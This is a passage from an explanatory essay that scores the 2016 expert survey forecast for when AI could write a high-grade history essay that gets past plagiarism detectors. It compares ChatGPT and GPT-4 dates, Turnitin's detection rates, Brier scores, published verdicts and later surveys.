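Under the broad reading, the result also depends on when the essay is tested. Turnitin's first detector, used from April to December 2023, mainly recognised the style of GPT-3.5. When the company later tried it on 7,610 documents by GPT-4, it caught only 39.7%, while the second detector caught 76.8% of them. The same GPT-4 essay would have had about a 60% chance of getting past Turnitin's detector in November 2023 but about a 23% chance in January 2024. These are the company's own figures, and it generated the documents with elaborate prompts, so the rates for a simple request may differ.

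Improvements in AI, however, can make its text harder to detect. A detector built around GPT-4's predecessor, for example, failed to catch GPT-4's text. Jabarian and Imas expect the race between AI systems and detectors to continue and don't expect their own results to last. An AI system could therefore meet the condition one year, fail it the next and meet it again later.

That fits badly with what the respondents were forecasting, because the chance that a task becomes feasible within a given period can only rise as the period gets longer. The broad reading can still work if it only requires that an AI essay got past the detectors of its day at some point. According to Turnitin's figures, GPT-4's essays often did in 2023.

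## Dating the achievement and scoring the forecast

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so the two most plausible dates for the essay milestone are less than four months apart. Choosing between them makes little difference to the verdict, which depends far more on whether the forecast date used for comparison is 2023, 2026 or 2036.

### When the essay became feasible

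ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 6.5 years after the survey. Its essays usually got past text-matching software, but teachers mostly gave its history essays middling marks, so its release works as the achievement date only if an AP 4 counts as a high grade. GPT-4's release, about 6.8 years after the survey, is the safer date.

Both of these are release dates, but the survey asked when a top lab would be within a year of a working system, which comes earlier. If OpenAI had a working essay writer in March 2023, it was within a year of having one from March 2022, so the task was feasible by then. The same reasoning moves ChatGPT's date back to the end of 2021. Both estimates assume that the model could write the essays as released. If GPT-4 had needed another six months of work on history essays, the task would have been feasible by September 2022 at the latest.

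The true date could be earlier still, because OpenAI was building general-purpose models and might have reached the milestone sooner if it had concentrated on essays. GPT-3, released in 2020, is the obvious candidate. The Detroit teacher who tried it found its writing generic, but she used the model as released, and OpenAI might have improved it a lot in a year. Its successor, GPT-3.5, scored a 4 on both AP history exams. However, OpenAI took more than two years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and even ChatGPT's essays were not clearly good enough. So 2020 is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

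The table shows how early each date would be, in years:

| Forecast date for an even chance | ChatGPT (November 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | A year before GPT-4 (March 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 (fixed probabilities, 20 people) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Start of 2026 (all 42 people combined) | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Mid-2036 (fixed years, 22 people) | 13.5 | 13.2 | 14.2 |

AI met the essay milestone roughly when the first forecast predicted, about three years earlier than the published one predicted, and more than 13 years earlier than the last.

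### How likely the two groups thought it was

Measuring the gap in years treats each forecast as a single date, but the respondents gave probabilities. The forecasts can instead be scored by how likely each group thought it was that the essay would be feasible within 6.5 years.

The fixed-probabilities group's medians were 10% at 2 years and 50% at 7 years. A straight line between them gives

10% + 40% × (6.5 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 46%

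The fixed-years group wasn't asked about anything sooner than ten years, for which its median answer was 25%. One way to fill the gap is to assume the same chance of success every year. A yearly chance of about 2.8% adds up to 25% over ten years, and over 6.5 years it gives

1 − 0.75^(6.5/10) = 17%

Both figures are approximations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning these surveys' answers into a curve takes several judgement calls. Reading a probability off the curve does too. For example, using the fixed-years group's average answer of 36% instead of its median raises the 17% to 25%. On any of these assumptions, the fixed-probabilities group thought success by late 2022 was nearly as likely as not, and the fixed-years group thought it unlikely.

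The Brier score measures the error in these forecasts. For a single event that happened, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and 100%, so a forecast of 46% scores 0.29 and one of 17% scores 0.69. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Scoring at 6.5 years is hard on both groups, though. A forecaster's probability rises with time, so a forecast looks worst at the moment the event happens. It would be fairer to use a date chosen in advance, such as the middle of 2026, because the questionnaire required the fixed-years group to give a probability for ten years ahead. By then AI could write the essay, at least if "plagiarism detectors" means text-matching software. The group's median of 25% scores 0.56. The other group's 65%, read off a straight line between its medians, scores 0.12. The published forecast of just above 50% scores a little under 0.25, but that is almost no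 evidence of its quality, since a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Some individuals did much worse than their group. At least one person in the fixed-years group gave a 0% chance that AI would write the essay within ten years, which gets the worst possible score of 1. At least one person in the other group gave a 90% chance within two years, and nothing suggests that any lab could have done it by 2018.

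### The published verdicts

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities judged all 32 milestones. He marked the essay milestone false because he had found no school essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and he thought someone would have publicised one by then. The nearest example he had seen was a university social policy essay, assembled from selected paragraphs, that got a passing mark of 53. When a commenter pointed him to a New York Times article, he replied that the student in it had probably not used ChatGPT for the whole essay.

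This argument seems weak, because ChatGPT had been out for less than three months and pupils who got an A with it had good reason not to say so. But the marks that teachers published in those months were mostly mediocre, so his verdict on ChatGPT was defensible.

He soon agreed with a commenter that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, was good enough. He later wrote that GPT-4 met the criteria, though he hadn't looked into it in depth. He left his table unchanged because these systems came after his February cut-off, but he conceded that counting GPT-4 would be reasonable, since OpenAI seemed to have finished it by then. Under the survey's definition, GPT-4 should count even if it hadn't been released.

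In June 2023 the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, marked the essay as achieved in 2023. Because the median forecast of seven years also gives 2023, he concluded that the experts had been exactly right. He called the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling" and credited it to the whole panel of 352.

That is too generous for the essay forecast. The seven-year median came from only 20 people, and he left out the much later dates that the other framing implied. His paraphrase, that AI would "probably" be writing history essays in 2023, also overstates a 50% chance.

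The two verdicts differ less than they seem to. Alexander lists five milestones that ChatGPT met, and the essay does not seem to be among them, so he too was presumably crediting a later model. The verdicts are also not independent, because Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's post.

### How much the essay changes the experts' score

Levermore also calculated a Brier score for all 32 milestones together:

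B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p₃₂ − o₃₂)²] / 32

Here p is the probability the experts gave to a milestone, and o is 1 if he judged that it had happened and 0 if not. He first got 0.19, then 0.21 after changing his mind about two other milestones.

To find each p, he looked at what the experts had predicted for 5.5 years after the survey. About 6.5 years had passed, but he subtracted one because a system public in February 2023 must have been feasible a year before. For the essay, 5.5 years falls between the medians for a 10% and a 50% chance, and he rounded down to 10% instead of estimating a value in between.

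The essay contributes (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 to the sum if it is marked false and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is marked true. The difference of 0.80, divided by 32, is 0.025, so marking it true raises the experts' score from 0.21 to about 0.24.

Someone who knew nothing and gave every milestone a 50% chance would score 0.25. Changing this one verdict removes more than half of the experts' lead over that score. Most of the change in score comes from Levermore's rounding, which he says himself penalises the experts unfairly. A straight line between the medians gives a 38% chance at 5.5 years, and with that figure, marking the essay true would add only 0.0075.

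He also tested whether the experts were too cautious or too bold. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Counting the essay milestone as met raises the slower version's score to about 0.29. The faster version's score doesn't change, because it gives the essay a 50% chance, which scores the same whether or not the milestone was met. The experts' actual dates still beat both versions. They also beat a random shuffle of the forecasts among the milestones, which scored 0.31, although he tried only one shuffle.

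All of these scores leave out the fixed-years respondents, because none of their deadlines had passed in 2023. That half of the respondents did worse on the essay forecast. Their first deadline passed in mid-2026, but nobody seems to have published a new scoring of the 2016 milestones since.

### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked the essay question again between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Grace and colleagues report that 738 researchers took part, drawn from the same two conferences as in 2016. According to Alexander, the researchers' median forecast for when AI would be able to write the essay was 2025.

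ChatGPT came out less than four months after the 2022 survey closed, and GPT-4 a little over seven months after. If GPT-4 met the milestone, the task was already feasible in the summer of 2022. The 2022 respondents' median forecast was less accurate than that of the 2016 respondents, even though they had six more years of evidence.

The 2023 survey ran in October, almost a year after ChatGPT's release and seven months after GPT-4's. It had 2,778 respondents and collected around 250 estimates for each task, compared with 42 for the essay in 2016. Grace and colleagues plot the essay's forecast date on a chart without stating the year. It appears to be the second-earliest of the 39 tasks, after writing simple Python code. It comes before building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model, both of which respondents expected by 2028.

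The fitted curves all start at zero on the day of the survey, so the method can't produce an answer of "already feasible". But if nearly everyone had answered "zero years", the 50% date would have been very close to October 2023, and the answers don't suggest that they did. Between the two surveys, the average wait for a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities group fell by 1.24 years, excluding the most extreme answers. About 1.3 years had passed, so the expected date hardly moved, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime. If the 2022 median of three years fell by a similar amount, a typical respondent in October 2023 still thought the essay was nearly two years away.

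There may be a newer survey. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that "our 2024 survey results should be out soon". AI Impacts does not seem to have published them yet.

### Why the later answers were worse

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not impossible task, rather than forecasting a date, and that they would pick much the same number whenever they were asked. Suppose they pick six years and AI first does the task in 2023. People who answered in 2016 would look much more prescient than people who answered in 2022, because they would miss by one year rather than five, although both groups used the same rule of thumb.

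The essay forecast fits this pattern only in part. If it had stayed the same number of years away, the median date would have moved by six years between the surveys, from 2023 to 2029, but it moved by two. Across all 32 milestones, he found a median shift of three years, halfway between no shift and the full six years. The forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people doesn't fit at all, because it moved a year earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

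The medians look like quick guesses, however. In 2016, 15 of the 32 milestones had a median of exactly ten years in the fixed-probabilities framing, including tasks as different as assembling Lego and writing a top-forty song. In the 2022 medians that Alexander lists, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years. Respondents seem to have chosen a round number both times, but a smaller one in 2022, so they had noticed that AI was speeding up.

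Another explanation is that respondents didn't know what AI could already do. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. The median forecast for that milestone in the 2022 survey was still 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already achieved, and decided they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checked this against the five milestones that ChatGPT met soon after the survey. Those hadn't been met when respondents were asked about them, and respondents still expected them to take between four and ten years.

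Ignorance of the latest models could explain the 2022 essay forecast. Few respondents are likely to have known what OpenAI was about to release, and GPT-3, the best-known public model, did not write A-grade history essays from a short prompt. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the October 2023 forecast, because almost all machine-learning researchers must have heard of ChatGPT by then.

By then, respondents seem more likely to have read the question strictly. Someone who had seen ChatGPT invent quotations might well have doubted that it would earn high grades, and someone who took "plagiarism detectors" to include AI-writing detectors could reasonably have answered "not yet". The survey had no question about how respondents understood the task, so its results can't distinguish those who set a high standard from those who guessed.

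### What the essay says about expert accuracy

The 2016 respondents could not have based their dates on the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models that eventually wrote such essays, because Google researchers only published it in 2017. It was therefore probably largely luck that the median landed within months of GPT-4, especially as a different wording would have moved it by 13 years.

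Levermore found that text generation, including essay writing, and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. By his count, AI had already met several language milestones with median forecasts of ten years, including answering open-ended questions and writing simple Python code. Much of this progress came from the same kind of model, so these milestones are closer to one surprise than to several independent ones. An average over all 32 milestones hides the early progress in language because delays in robotics offset it.

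More recent forecasts have a mixed record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that another group of forecasters was about right on benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue. That group was forecasting only about a year ahead, which is much easier than what the 42 people who answered the essay question in 2016 had to do.
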